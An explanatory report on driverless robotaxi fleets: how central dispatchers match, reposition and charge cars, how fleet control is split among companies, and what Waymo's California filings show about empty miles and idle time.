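# Centrally Dispatched Self-Driving Fleets: Effects on Cities, Markets and Public Control of Transport

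## What a centrally dispatched driverless fleet is

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers within a defined area without a human driver. A centrally dispatched driverless fleet is a group of robotaxis dispatched by one software system, the central dispatcher, which matches cars to riders and determines where empty cars go. The operator is the company that runs the fleet and is responsible for it.

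Google began a self-driving car project in 2009 that later became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona. In 2022 the Chinese search company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing under the name Apollo Go. As of late 2026, robotaxis carry passengers in many American and Chinese cities and in the Gulf, and small services are starting in Europe.

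A robotaxi fleet's effects on traffic, parking and fares, and its operator's power over a city's transport, depend at least as much on the dispatcher as on how well the cars drive. Passengers never see the dispatcher, and most public argument about robotaxis is about whether the software drives more safely than a person.

### One trip, from request to drop-off

For an ordinary ride in San Francisco, a passenger enters a destination in the app, sees a price and a waiting time, and confirms. The request goes to the operator's servers, where the central dispatcher compares the positions, battery levels and current jobs of nearby cars and assigns the trip to one of them. The car's onboard software does not assess whether the trip is worth taking.

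Software in the car does the driving. It reads the cameras, radar and laser sensors, and it controls steering, speed, lane changes and the exact spot where the car pulls over. This has to happen on board because a link to a distant server can lag or drop. The dispatcher sets the destination. The car and the operator both influence the route. A car can plan its own, but the operator collects speeds from every car in the fleet and can tell all of them at once to avoid a street.

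The driving software occasionally meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a delivery van blocking the only open lane. The car then slows or stops and sends a request to remote assistance, staff who help from a distance. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, describes these staff as teleoperators who steer the cars. But according to a 2024 Waymo blog post on what the company calls fleet response, staff look at the camera images and say which lanes are closed or suggest a path, while the driving software keeps control of the car and can disregard the suggestion. Driving a car remotely is a separate practice, and operators differ on whether and when they allow it.

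Requests for help are fairly common. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops from July to September 2026, about four for every hundred rides, or one for roughly every 206 miles of driving. The figures come from reports that Waymo must file with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses ride services. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter even though the cars drove much more without passengers, so an empty car seems to need help about as often as one carrying passengers.

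When a trip ends, the dispatcher may assign the car another rider at once or leave it parked. It may also reposition the car, sending it empty to a place where riders are likely to appear, or send it to a depot, the yard where staff charge, clean and repair the fleet. Stumpf points out that robotaxis still need people to vacuum them and plug them in.

### Vehicle miles and empty miles

Transport planners measure this driving in vehicle miles traveled, the total distance that all vehicles on a road network drive in a given period, with or without passengers. A car that takes two people four miles adds four vehicle miles, or eight if it first drove four miles to pick them up.

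Those first four are empty miles, the miles a car drives with no passenger aboard. The taxi trade calls driving empty deadheading. A ride-hailing car with only its driver inside also counts as empty. Some empty miles take a car to a rider who has already booked, while others, such as repositioning and trips to and from the depot, aren't tied to any ride.

Hubbard reports from the California filings that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in those three months, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. The average ride was 4.25 miles long. Across the quarter's 4.08 million rides, the cars drove about 3.9 empty miles per ride.

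### What changes when nobody can refuse

For a passenger, a robotaxi resembles ride-hailing, which means booking a car with a human driver through an app such as Uber or Lyft. The apps look much the same, and in both cases a dispatcher matches passengers with cars. The two services differ in what the dispatcher can order the cars or drivers to do.

Ride-hailing drivers generally supply their own cars, whether owned, leased or rented, and pay for fuel and upkeep. They choose when to log on and may turn down trips, so the dispatcher sends them offers. If Uber wants more cars outside a stadium late at night, it raises fares there or pays a bonus, and then depends on enough drivers finding that worthwhile. Drivers' freedom to decline trips has limits. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, not independent contractors, partly because Uber tracked how many trips each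 driver declined and logged off those who declined too many. But a driver who does not want a long trip at the end of a shift can still decline it and go home.

The operator of a driverless fleet can direct every car without regard to drivers' hours or income. It can station twenty empty cars in a quiet district for an hour because it expects riders there later, recharge half the fleet at three in the morning, or put every car on a slightly slower route to keep a crowded street clear. A ride-hailing company cannot order its drivers to do these things. Most of the hoped-for gains from driverless fleets come from this control: shorter waits, fewer cars for the same number of riders, and perhaps smoother traffic.

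Central command is also the source of the risks. If the operator decides that a neighborhood isn't worth serving, every car leaves it, whereas in a fleet with human drivers, some who live nearby would keep working there. A single update can spread a software fault to the entire fleet. If a ride-hailing company's servers fail, bookings stop, but drivers can still move their cars out of the road. The same kind of failure in a driverless fleet can leave the cars standing in traffic.

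### Who is in control when several companies share a fleet

This section has so far assumed that one company does everything. That is nearly true of Waymo in San Francisco, where it writes the driving software, runs the dispatcher and the app, and sets the fares. If Waymo also forced its rivals out, San Francisco would have the simplest kind of single control, with one company serving a city. No large city has reached that point yet, and human drivers for Uber and Lyft still work in San Francisco.

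Elsewhere, several companies often split the work. Chinese robotaxi companies mostly expand abroad by supplying technology to local partners instead of paying for whole fleets themselves (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*). WeRide, for example, plans to start a service in Madrid by the end of 2026, for which it will supply the driving technology, Uber will bring the passengers, and AVOMO will run the cars locally (Monika, 2026, *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026*). With this arrangement, it is not obvious which company a city official should contact when a car blocks a tram line.

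Splitting the work this way allows a second kind of single control, in which one company supplies the driving software for several brands. Pony.ai, another Chinese developer, sells robotaxis to partners and then collects a license fee for as long as the cars run. In Zagreb, Croatia, riders can book its cars through Uber or through the app of a local company, Verne (杨, 2026, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*). A flaw in Pony.ai's driving software would affect both services. In London, Baidu is testing its cars with both Uber and Lyft, so two competitors may end up offering rides that use the same driving software.

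The remaining kind is a single booking app that covers several fleets, and Uber is the clearest case. It offers Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta and Pony.ai's in Zagreb, and it is due to offer WeRide's in Madrid. Such an app can control which fleet gets each rider and has a large say in the fare, but it does not control how the cars drive. If most people in a city open the same app out of habit, even a new operator with excellent cars may have to accept that app's terms.

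A city's driverless car market can look competitive and still depend on a single company. A regulator who saw three car brands on the street could miss that one company wrote the software for all of them, or that every booking passed through one app.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. It does not publish exact numbers, so the figures come from reporters. In *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, DiMauro (2026) put the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion the company had just borrowed. Stumpf mentions an interim target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. He counts 15 major cities in eight states and more than half a million paid rides a week. Most of those rides are in California, which had about 357,000 a week in September by Hubbard's figures.

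The cars are spread unevenly across cities. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio.

Two Chinese companies publish the size of their fleets. Pony AI's third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), give more than 2,300 at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. The two counts add up to more cars than Waymo had, though WeRide's includes cars that partners abroad paid for.

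Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi operator. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's latest results, gives the number of cities it has reached and the distance its cars drove, but not the number of cars. The service had reached 30 cities by October, apparently including some where it is still testing. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles) between July and September, well below what Waymo drove in California alone.

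The other American operators are much smaller or newer. Tesla began its robotaxi rides only in 2025 and, in Stumpf's judgment, isn't close to Waymo's scale. Amazon's Zoox, which builds a vehicle with no steering wheel, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a few dozen vehicles.

San Francisco is still far from running on a single driverless fleet, even though Waymo has more cars in that region than in any other. The best public measurement of ride-hailing there is old. *TNCs Today*, a 2017 report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, estimated from data collected in late 2016 that Uber and Lyft drivers made about 170,000 trips inside the city on a typical weekday, with around 5,700 cars on the street at the busiest time. Ten years later, Waymo gives about 51,000 rides a day in all of California, and its 1,200 or so cars around San Francisco cover an area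 roughly seven times the size of the city.

Waymo's California cars each complete at most about two dozen rides a day, if Bloomberg's estimates are about right. WeRide reports an average of 21 for its cars in China. At Waymo's rate, matching the number of ride-hailing trips made inside San Francisco in 2016 would take around 7,000 cars. Waymo has reportedly scheduled an expansion to 20,000 cars, though it may not meet that plan. If the San Francisco region kept its present share of the fleet, it would have about 6,000 of them, close to the number needed.

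A fleet that replaced ride-hailing would still not dominate the roads. The same 2017 report found that ride-hailing made up about 15% of vehicle trips within the city, and most of the rest were people driving their own cars. The relevant measure for traffic is fleet share, which is one operator's vehicle miles divided by everyone's vehicle miles on the same roads over the same period. An operator can provide nearly all of a city's robotaxi rides and still have a tiny fleet share.

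Waymo in California is in roughly that position. According to federal statistics, vehicles travel somewhat more than 300 billion miles a year in the state, so Waymo's 33.3 million miles in a quarter are about 0.04% of the state's driving in that period. Its share on the streets of central San Francisco must be far higher, but outsiders cannot calculate it from the filings because, as Hubbard notes, the public version omits the number of trips in each census tract.

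## How the dispatcher assigns, repositions and charges cars

The dispatcher's decisions about riders, empty cars and charging affect one another. A car that takes a rider to the airport, for example, ends up there with less charge. If the operator sells shared rides, the dispatcher also chooses which strangers travel together.

Robotaxi operators publish little about their own dispatchers. Ride-hailing companies have described theirs in more detail and tested them in live service, though with human drivers. The evidence on driverless fleets comes mostly from simulations, which often use old taxi records to represent rider demand.

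### Matching cars with riders

Sending each rider the nearest free car as soon as the request comes in can lengthen pick-up times overall. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), an account of Lyft's matching software written mostly by Lyft staff, gives an example. Rider 1 books at 6:00. Driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two, so B gets the trip. At 6:01 rider 2 books, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is already taken, so A gets the trip, and the two pick-ups take 12 minutes in total. If the software had waited a minute and sent A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, they would have taken 8 minutes, plus the minute rider 1 spent waiting for a decision.

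Lyft therefore matches in batches. Every few seconds its software collects the waiting riders and free drivers, scores each possible pair, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total score, using no rider or driver twice. This is called a maximum-weight matching, and a method from 1955 solves it exactly. To keep the problem small, the software leaves out pairs that make no sense.

Waiting longer before each match gives the software more pairs to choose from, but it makes the earliest riders wait longer. *Dynamic Batching of Online Arrivals to Leverage Economies of Scale* (2023) describes this trade-off. The interval can also vary, and in *Timing the Match* (2025) a program learns when to run each match to minimize total waiting time.

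Nearest-car matching works worst when cars are scarce. The nearest free car may be far away, and it can't serve anyone else while it drives to the rider, which leaves fewer free cars for the next request. Azagirre and colleagues use the industry's name for this spiral, the wild goose chase. According to *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025), a mathematical analysis, nearest-driver dispatch can settle into several stable states, some with long pick-ups. So a city could be stuck with poor service even though the same drivers and riders could support a better one.

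Matching is simpler in a driverless fleet. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026) explains that Lyft's software has to multiply the score of each driver-rider pair by the chance that the driver accepts. In the paper's simulations, finding a driver took about 39 seconds on average, even when Lyft offered each trip to several drivers at once and took the first to accept. A robotaxi has no driver to decline a trip, so the multiplier is always one and the car can set off immediately.

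### Repositioning as a flow problem

Matching only serves people who have already booked. In a given hour, most cities have more trips in one direction than in the other. On a weekday morning, many people travel from the suburbs to downtown and few go the other way, so cars pile up downtown while the suburbs run out. The dispatcher corrects this by repositioning empty cars.

Researchers usually write repositioning as a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard tool of logistics. Divide the city into zones. Let t_ij be the driving time from zone i to zone j, and let x_ij be the number of empty cars that the dispatcher sends from i to j. The task is to choose every x_ij, none of them negative, so as to

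minimize the sum of t_ij × x_ij over all pairs of zones,

while making sure that in each zone

empty cars arriving − empty cars leaving = cars short.

A zone's shortage is the number of riders who leave it minus the number who arrive, so a zone with cars to spare has a negative shortage. Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee (2017) use this formulation to study rival fleets in *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services*. They point out that its solution is the lowest cost any operator could reach while serving everyone, even with hindsight.

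Take a city with three zones, a suburb A, a downtown B and an airport C, and the following trips in one hour:

| From | To A | To B | To C | Riders leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb A | – | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Downtown B | 40 | – | 30 | 70 |
| Airport C | 10 | 10 | – | 20 |
| Riders arriving | 50 | 110 | 50 | 210 |

The suburb loses 120 cars and gets 50 back, so it is 70 short. Downtown has 40 to spare and the airport 30, which exactly covers the shortage, so all the spare cars must go to the suburb. An empty car needs 15 minutes to get there from downtown and 25 from the airport. The airport's cars should drive directly, because the trip to downtown takes 20 minutes and going that way would take 35 in total. The best plan therefore takes 40 × 15 + 30 × 25 = 1,350 car-minutes of empty driving. A person can work this out for three zones, but the dispatcher needs a mathematical method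 for several hundred, any of which might supply any other.

A perfect dispatcher therefore makes 70 empty trips for 210 paid ones, or one for every three. Better software cannot lower that number, because the suburb needs 70 more cars than its arriving riders bring. Each additional rider from downtown to the suburb saves an empty trip of 15 minutes. Each additional rider from the suburb to downtown adds one of 15 minutes, and each additional rider from the suburb to the airport adds one of 25. So to the dispatcher, a car in the suburb is worth 15 minutes more than one downtown and 25 minutes more than one at the airport.

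The example omits the drive to each pick-up and the trips to the depot, both of which add to the empty miles that Waymo reports in California. It also assumes that the next hour will have the same pattern of trips. If the flow reverses in the evening, an operator with cars to spare could leave the 70 cars parked until evening trips bring them back.

### Planning for riders who have not booked yet

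The dispatcher in the example knows all 210 trips in advance, but a real one has only a forecast, which will be wrong in places. A common solution, called model predictive control, is to forecast demand over some period ahead, compute the best plan for the whole period, carry out only the first step, and then repeat the process with a new forecast. *Real-time Operation of Electric Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand System Considering Power System Regulation* (2025) lists two common alternatives. One is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The other is approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the long-run value of each possible situation instead of calculating it exactly.

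Planning ahead takes much more computation in a large city, since the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of zones and with each added time step. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (Tresca, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses learning only for the part that depends on the future. The dispatcher first matches free cars to riders by ordinary optimization. A neural network, trained in simulation, then sets the share of idle cars that each zone should have, and the dispatcher solves a minimum-cost flow problem like the one above to get the cars there. The network does not plan individual trips, and the operator can still impose hard limits on what the cars do.

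They tested this on a traffic simulation of Luxembourg between 4 and 6 p.m., with the city divided into ten zones:

| Dispatcher | Profit | Spent on repositioning | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repositions | $34,700 | $0 | 269 seconds |
| Spreads idle cars evenly | $36,000 | $1,900 | 143 seconds |
| Learned policy | $36,700 | $1,350 | 133 seconds |
| Planner with an imperfect forecast | $37,400 | $440 | 281 seconds |
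| Planner with a perfect forecast | $37,600 | $560 | 165 seconds |

Repositioning of any kind raised profit. The learned policy earned about 2% less than the planner with an imperfect forecast, but its riders waited less than half as long. Waits were longer under the planner because it maximized profit, and in this simulation a rider who waits almost five minutes pays the same fare as one who waits two.

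Learned policies can also fail badly when conditions change. In a separate test, Tresca and colleagues suddenly shifted demand to one New York neighborhood. The policy trained only on the city's normal pattern earned $24,700, while the planner with an imperfect forecast earned $47,500. A version trained on several cities earned $49,800, and perfect foresight would have earned $57,500. An operator also can't simply let a new policy learn on the street. In their simulation, training one from scratch wasted more than $1.1 million, mostly on needless empty driving, before it matched a policy that had first learned from past records.

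The best live test comes from Lyft. Its software continually estimates how much a free driver at each place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 a.m. make $300 and $150, the estimate for that place and hour is their average, $225. A trip's score is its fare, plus the estimate for its destination, minus the estimate for the driver's current location, with a discount for the time the trip takes. Suppose the fare to San Francisco is $45 and a driver arriving there can expect another $200. Leaving the discount aside, the trip scores $45 + $200 − $225 = $20. This is the same idea as the car-minutes in the three-zone city, but measured in dollars. The software corrects its estimates after every match, so they rose in Miami on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and fell back a few days later.

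In 2021 Lyft tested the new software by switching whole regions back and forth between it and the old software. Splitting riders into two groups would not have worked, because both groups would have drawn on the same drivers. Azagirre and colleagues report that requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. They estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year, based on Lyft's internal models.

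A robotaxi fleet might gain more or less from better matching than Lyft did. Lyft's software could move drivers only by choosing their next rides, and it took two to three hours to shift them noticeably. A robotaxi dispatcher can also reposition empty cars, but an operator that already does this well has less to gain from better matching.

### When a car should recharge

Most robotaxis are electric, and they work long enough hours to need charging during the day. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) estimates that Waymo's Jaguars, which have a range of about 250 miles, could run down their batteries in about six hours of continuous city driving. A depot visit then takes about an hour. Depot space is also limited. Waymo's San Francisco depot had 19 charging stations, each for two cars, when a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI visited in March 2024 (*Waymo's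 investments in San Francisco may be paying off*).

The simplest rule is to keep every car working until its battery reaches a safe minimum, then send it to the depot. This reduces the time lost to charging visits, since each one requires a drive to the depot and time to plug in, however full the battery is. But charging earlier can be cheaper when a car is already near the depot. If a car there has a third of its charge left and takes one more rider across town, it may have to drive all the way back empty.

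Afèche and colleagues prove that, under steady demand, the best policy sets a charge level for each zone, below which the dispatcher sends a free car to the depot rather than to another zone. That level is higher where the depot is near, local demand is weak or fares are low. Above it, repositioning may be worthwhile, and the car's charge helps determine where it should go. Extra charge is worth more in a zone far from the depot, because it postpones a long trip back. So the dispatcher should keep cars with little charge near the depot and send fully charged ones further out.

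One model has 7,000 robotaxis serving Manhattan from a single depot in Queens, with demand and fares taken from Uber and Lyft trips in 2025. Downtown, which is far from the depot and has many riders, cars kept working until their batteries fell to the 20% minimum. Uptown cars returned to the depot with more charge left. After midnight, the charge level at which cars returned rose by up to 17.5 percentage points in nine zones of upper Manhattan, because a car that leaves the street at that hour misses few fares.

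Compared with a dispatcher that ignores charge until the battery reaches its minimum, the best policy earned at least 10.5% more profit in the afternoon and evening peak and at least 30.1% more after midnight. A real operator probably already takes some account of charge, so its gain would be smaller. The gain also shrank when six depots replaced the single distant one, though it stayed above 2.5%. Two crude rules achieved 82.9% of the gain without the full calculation. One sets when cars return to the depot, and the other keeps low-charge cars out of the zones where charge matters most. The second rule alone achieved 79.1%.

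When the depot could charge less than about 13% of the fleet at once, the best plan no longer included early charging, because cars with nearly empty batteries needed every charging place. At that ratio, Waymo's 38 charging places in San Francisco in 2024 would allow early charging for a fleet of up to about 290 cars.

### Sharing a ride with strangers

Pooling means that one car carries riders with separate bookings at the same time. The dispatcher then has to match cars with groups of riders, and the number of possible groups is enormous. Huang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control with Ride-Sharing*, reduce that number by considering only groups in which every pair of riders is compatible, meaning that a single car could serve both without making either wait too long or arrive too late. For each remaining group and each possible car, the software finds the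 best order of pick-ups and drop-offs. It then chooses the best combination of groups and cars across the city.

*Phase Transition in Taxi Dynamics and Impact of Ridesharing* (2018) describes a study by Javier Alonso-Mora and colleagues, which concluded that with pooled rides, a fleet 15% the size of New York's taxi fleet could meet the city's demand for taxis. The study assumed that every passenger would share whenever possible.

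In the ride-hailing records that *K-Prototype Segmentation Analysis on Large-scale Ridesourcing Trip Data* (2020) analyzes, riders agreed to share on only 26.7% of trips. The software found them a partner on 68.5% of those, so 18.3% of all rides were pooled. Shared rides also took longer, averaging 23.0 minutes for trips of about 10 kilometers in Chicago, compared with 20.1 minutes for single rides, according to *Incentive-driven transition to high ride-sharing adoption* (2020).

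Pooling works better when more riders share. *Scale Effects in Ridesplitting* (2023) found that in Chicago in 2019, detours were shorter where more riders shared, and riders were more likely to be matched where more of them were willing to share. Pooling may therefore be unattractive partly because few people do it, and it would be easier for a large fleet with many riders than for a small one. The benefit depends on having enough cars. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated small driverless shuttles in two parts of Atlanta. Tripling the number of riders raised waits so much that one rider in twenty waited more than 53 minutes in one area and more than 37 in the other.

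The amount of pooling depends on a software setting. The simulator in *Advancing Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulation* (2026) uses a number to set how heavily a car's detour counts against a proposed match. At zero, the software ignores these detours, so riders get fairly direct trips but few share, and the fleet runs inefficiently. As the number rises, cars fill up and riders' journeys lengthen. In one of the two test cases, the service steadily lost riders as the number rose. In the other, waits shortened at first, and the service was most popular at a middle setting.

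### Choosing what the dispatcher optimizes

The operator chooses the goal for every method in this section. Lyft sets its goal through the scores in its matching software, and the same mathematics works for different goals. Scores based on pick-up time give riders the shortest pick-ups, while scores based on future earnings move drivers toward the busiest areas.

In the three-zone city, different goals can lead to very different plans. An operator that wanted no repositioning could still carry 130 of the 210 riders by accepting only as many trips out of each zone as cars arrive there, but it would turn away 70 of the 120 people trying to leave the suburb. An operator that had promised to serve everyone would use the 1,350 car-minutes of repositioning. One that wanted the most profit would fall somewhere between, taking a rider from the suburb to the airport only if the fare covered the ride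 and the 25-minute empty drive back. An operator mainly concerned with waiting times would use more than 1,350 car-minutes and keep additional cars parked in the suburb.

Simulations of real cities show the same conflicts. When Tresca and colleagues raised their learned policy's penalty for moving cars, the cars moved less, profit rose and riders waited longer. In the Manhattan model of Afèche and colleagues, repositioning took up 25.8% of the fleet's time. That fell to 4.3% when the dispatcher could accept or refuse riders by destination, because it could pick riders who were going where cars were needed. This would cut empty miles, but some riders would be refused because of where they were going.

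Fuel use can also conflict with service. Huang and colleagues simulated a pooled fleet of gasoline cars using travel patterns from Ann Arbor, Michigan. They found that a dispatcher that ignored fuel could raise the fleet's consumption because the cars drove more while empty. Including fuel in the dispatcher's goal cut total consumption by 7% while riders still got good service.

Coverage suffers most clearly when profit is the only goal. Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, simulated an operator with 850 robotaxis in southern Manhattan on a September afternoon and evening, using taxi records from 2013. Its software learned to set fares and reposition cars to maximize profit. On average, 26% of the zones fell below a target of serving 60% of trip requests, and low-demand zones did worst. When the researchers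 charged the operator for each shortfall, the share fell to 16%, partly because the software moved more empty cars and partly because it lowered fares. The operator's profit dropped by about 9%, and the charges made up roughly three quarters of that loss.

Most of the remaining shortfalls came in the evening peak, when nearly every car was busy and sending one to a neglected zone meant taking it from another zone. In a test with a milder charge, 19% of zones missed the target with 850 cars and 9% with 1,250. The larger fleet earned more in total but less per car, which gives an operator a reason not to buy the extra cars.

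## Empty miles and total traffic

Quarterly filings in California are the best public record of how far robotaxis drive empty. Waymo withholds much of its trip-level data, but its monthly mileage totals are public.

### What Waymo's filings record

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up those totals from August 2023, when Waymo began full-time commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. In those 29 months the cars completed 13.8 million trips in the state and drove 86.3 million miles, with a passenger aboard for 53.6% of those miles. Trips, miles and passengers each grew by about 15% a month.

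The filings divide driving into three phases. Waiting miles are driven between a drop-off and the next booking, while the car repositions, circles or looks for somewhere to stop. Pick-up miles are driven to reach a rider who has booked, and occupied miles run from pick-up to drop-off. Abdelhalim counts both waiting and pick-up miles as empty.

Only 36% of the miles were occupied in the first month, but the share then rose and stayed between 55% and 57% from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to roughly 2.8 over the whole period. The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* summarizes a separate analysis of the same filings, which found that the empty share also fell, from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025.

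These figures suggest steady improvement that ended in 2025, but most of the improvement in empty miles per trip came much earlier. The website Platform Aeronaut compiles the monthly filings, and dividing its mileage totals by the number of rides gives the following:

| Month | Waiting miles per ride | Pick-up miles per ride | Occupied miles per ride | Occupied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 48% |
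| June 2024 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 47% |
| December 2024 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 49% |
| June 2025 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 57% |
| December 2025 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 57% |
| June 2026 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 58% |

Empty miles per ride fell from 5.1 to about 2.9 in the first four months, to December 2023, when the service was tiny. They were also about 2.9 in December 2025, so after the first four months the occupied share rose mainly because rides got longer. Abdelhalim thinks Waymo's expansion into the suburbs and onto freeways probably explains the longer rides since mid-2025. But in the second half of that year, empty miles per ride grew about as fast as ride length, so the share stopped rising.

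### Why the share stalled

Uneven demand makes some empty driving unavoidable, and Abdelhalim gave two more reasons for it in Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot*. Waymo's cars start from depots, while ride-hailing drivers start from homes spread across the region. A larger fleet puts a car closer to each rider, but it also puts more empty cars on the road, which offsets some of the gain.

In an example from *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an empty car's chance of getting a booking on a street is 1 − e^(−γλ/f). Here λ is the number of riders who book there each hour, f is the number of empty cars that pass along it each hour, and γ describes how easily cars and riders find each other. With γ set to 1, ten riders and ten empty cars, each car has a 63% chance, and on average 6.3 riders get a ride. Doubling the empty cars to twenty lowers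 each car's chance to 39% and raises the number of riders served to 7.9, an increase of about a quarter.

An operator may still want those additional cars, because short waits attract customers. According to New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation, ride-hailing companies using human drivers flooded the city's market with cars to keep waits short, and the drivers spent more than 40% of their working time without passengers.

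Filings for 2026 show that the occupied share of Waymo's miles in California rose slightly above the plateau, to 58%, from January to June and then fell sharply. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of miles were empty from July to September, which leaves 52.1% occupied, the lowest quarterly share since early 2025. The two sources count rides slightly differently. Platform Aeronaut, which includes Waymo's pilot program, counts 4.2 million rides for April to June, more than the 4.08 million that Hubbard calls a record for the following quarter. That difference is too small to account for the drop in the occupied share. A fleet that grew faster than its ridership could explain it, and Waymo did go from more than 3,500 cars nationwide in July to about 4,000 in October.

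Zoox, with only about 13,000 rides in California in June 2026, drives a larger share of its miles empty than Waymo does. Platform Aeronaut puts Zoox's share at 75% in January and 57% in June, while its monthly rides more than doubled. Waymo's share also fell early on before leveling off, and Zoox's may do the same.

### The New York comparison

In July 2026 the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns for less driving in New York, published a study of how robotaxis would affect the city. According to Open Plans' *NEW STUDY*, Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every occupied mile, while Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49. At those rates, a robotaxi would drive 14.8% more total miles than a ride-hailing car to provide the same rides.

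Abdelhalim's total for California implies a higher ratio, about 0.87 empty miles per occupied mile, because it includes the early months, when the cars drove mostly empty. March 2026, the last month available when the New York study came out, gives 0.71 on its own. The gap with New York's ride-hailing also depends on the months chosen. Hubbard's figures for July to September work out to 0.92, which would widen the gap from 14.8% to about 29%.

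The study's scenarios differ mainly in what the robotaxis replace. Streetsblog NYC, which has the same parent company as Open Plans, reports that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day, about 147 per car, if every existing taxi and ride-hailing trip continued. If they replaced only Uber and Lyft rides, the study's ratios imply about 38,000 more miles a day. Streetsblog NYC considers this second scenario more likely and concedes that "the increase in traffic is not massive".

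Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, replied that the company's empty driving was falling as it used its fleet more efficiently. Empty driving did fall in the filings up to June, but not in the next quarter. He also rejected the idea that Waymo could replace New York's whole ride-hailing fleet, since it had about 3,500 cars nationwide and the city has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. The size of Waymo's fleet limits how much traffic it could add, but does not rule out the 2,000-car scenario.

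Arielle Fleisher, who works on policy research at Waymo, made a better objection in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026). The study compares California with a much denser city, where cars travel less far to the next rider. She says roughly 40% of ride-hailing miles are generally empty, or 0.67 empty miles per occupied mile, which is close to Waymo's 0.71 and well above New York's 0.49. Much of the 14.8% may therefore reflect a difference between cities rather than between robotaxis and human drivers. Density may not fully explain New York's low figure, because the city also limits ride-hailing licenses and bases drivers' minimum pay partly on how busy they are.

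According to Nessen (2026), *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, the researchers withdrew the study after Waymo pointed out serious flaws in its safety analysis. The original had called Waymo's cars less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, but the revised version found that they had 62% fewer injury crashes. The conclusions about mileage and parking remain in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*.

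### Where idle cars wait

Published accounts of what Waymo's cars do between rides seem to conflict. The New York study estimates that in California they spend 58% of their waiting time parked. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Abdelhalim writes that they waited 3.5 million hours in 2025 and that, based on public information, none of that time was spent in designated parking spaces. He calls this time "empty cruising".

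The filings show that the cars can't have been cruising for most of those hours. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* defines waiting time as the time between passenger trips, whether or not the car is moving. In 2025 Waymo's cars drove 21 million waiting miles in California over 3.5 million hours, an average of 6 miles an hour. Even if the hours also include the drive to the next pick-up, the average is under 9. A car that drives at 14 miles an hour would average 6 if it stood still about 58% of the time, the same share as in the New York estimate.

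So the cars stand still for more than half of their waiting time, but not necessarily in spaces reserved for them. Fleisher says that Waymo prefers off-street lots, leaves no more than one waiting car on each side of a block, and avoids using the same spot repeatedly. Chris Kucera, a transport campaigner, points out in Streetsblog SF's *Op-Ed* (2026) that cars may already wait at any legal curb space in San Francisco if they follow the usual rules and pay the usual fees. All this is compatible with Abdelhalim's statement, because the public data don't record where a car stood. For the same reason, nobody outside the company can say how the time divides between lots and curbs.

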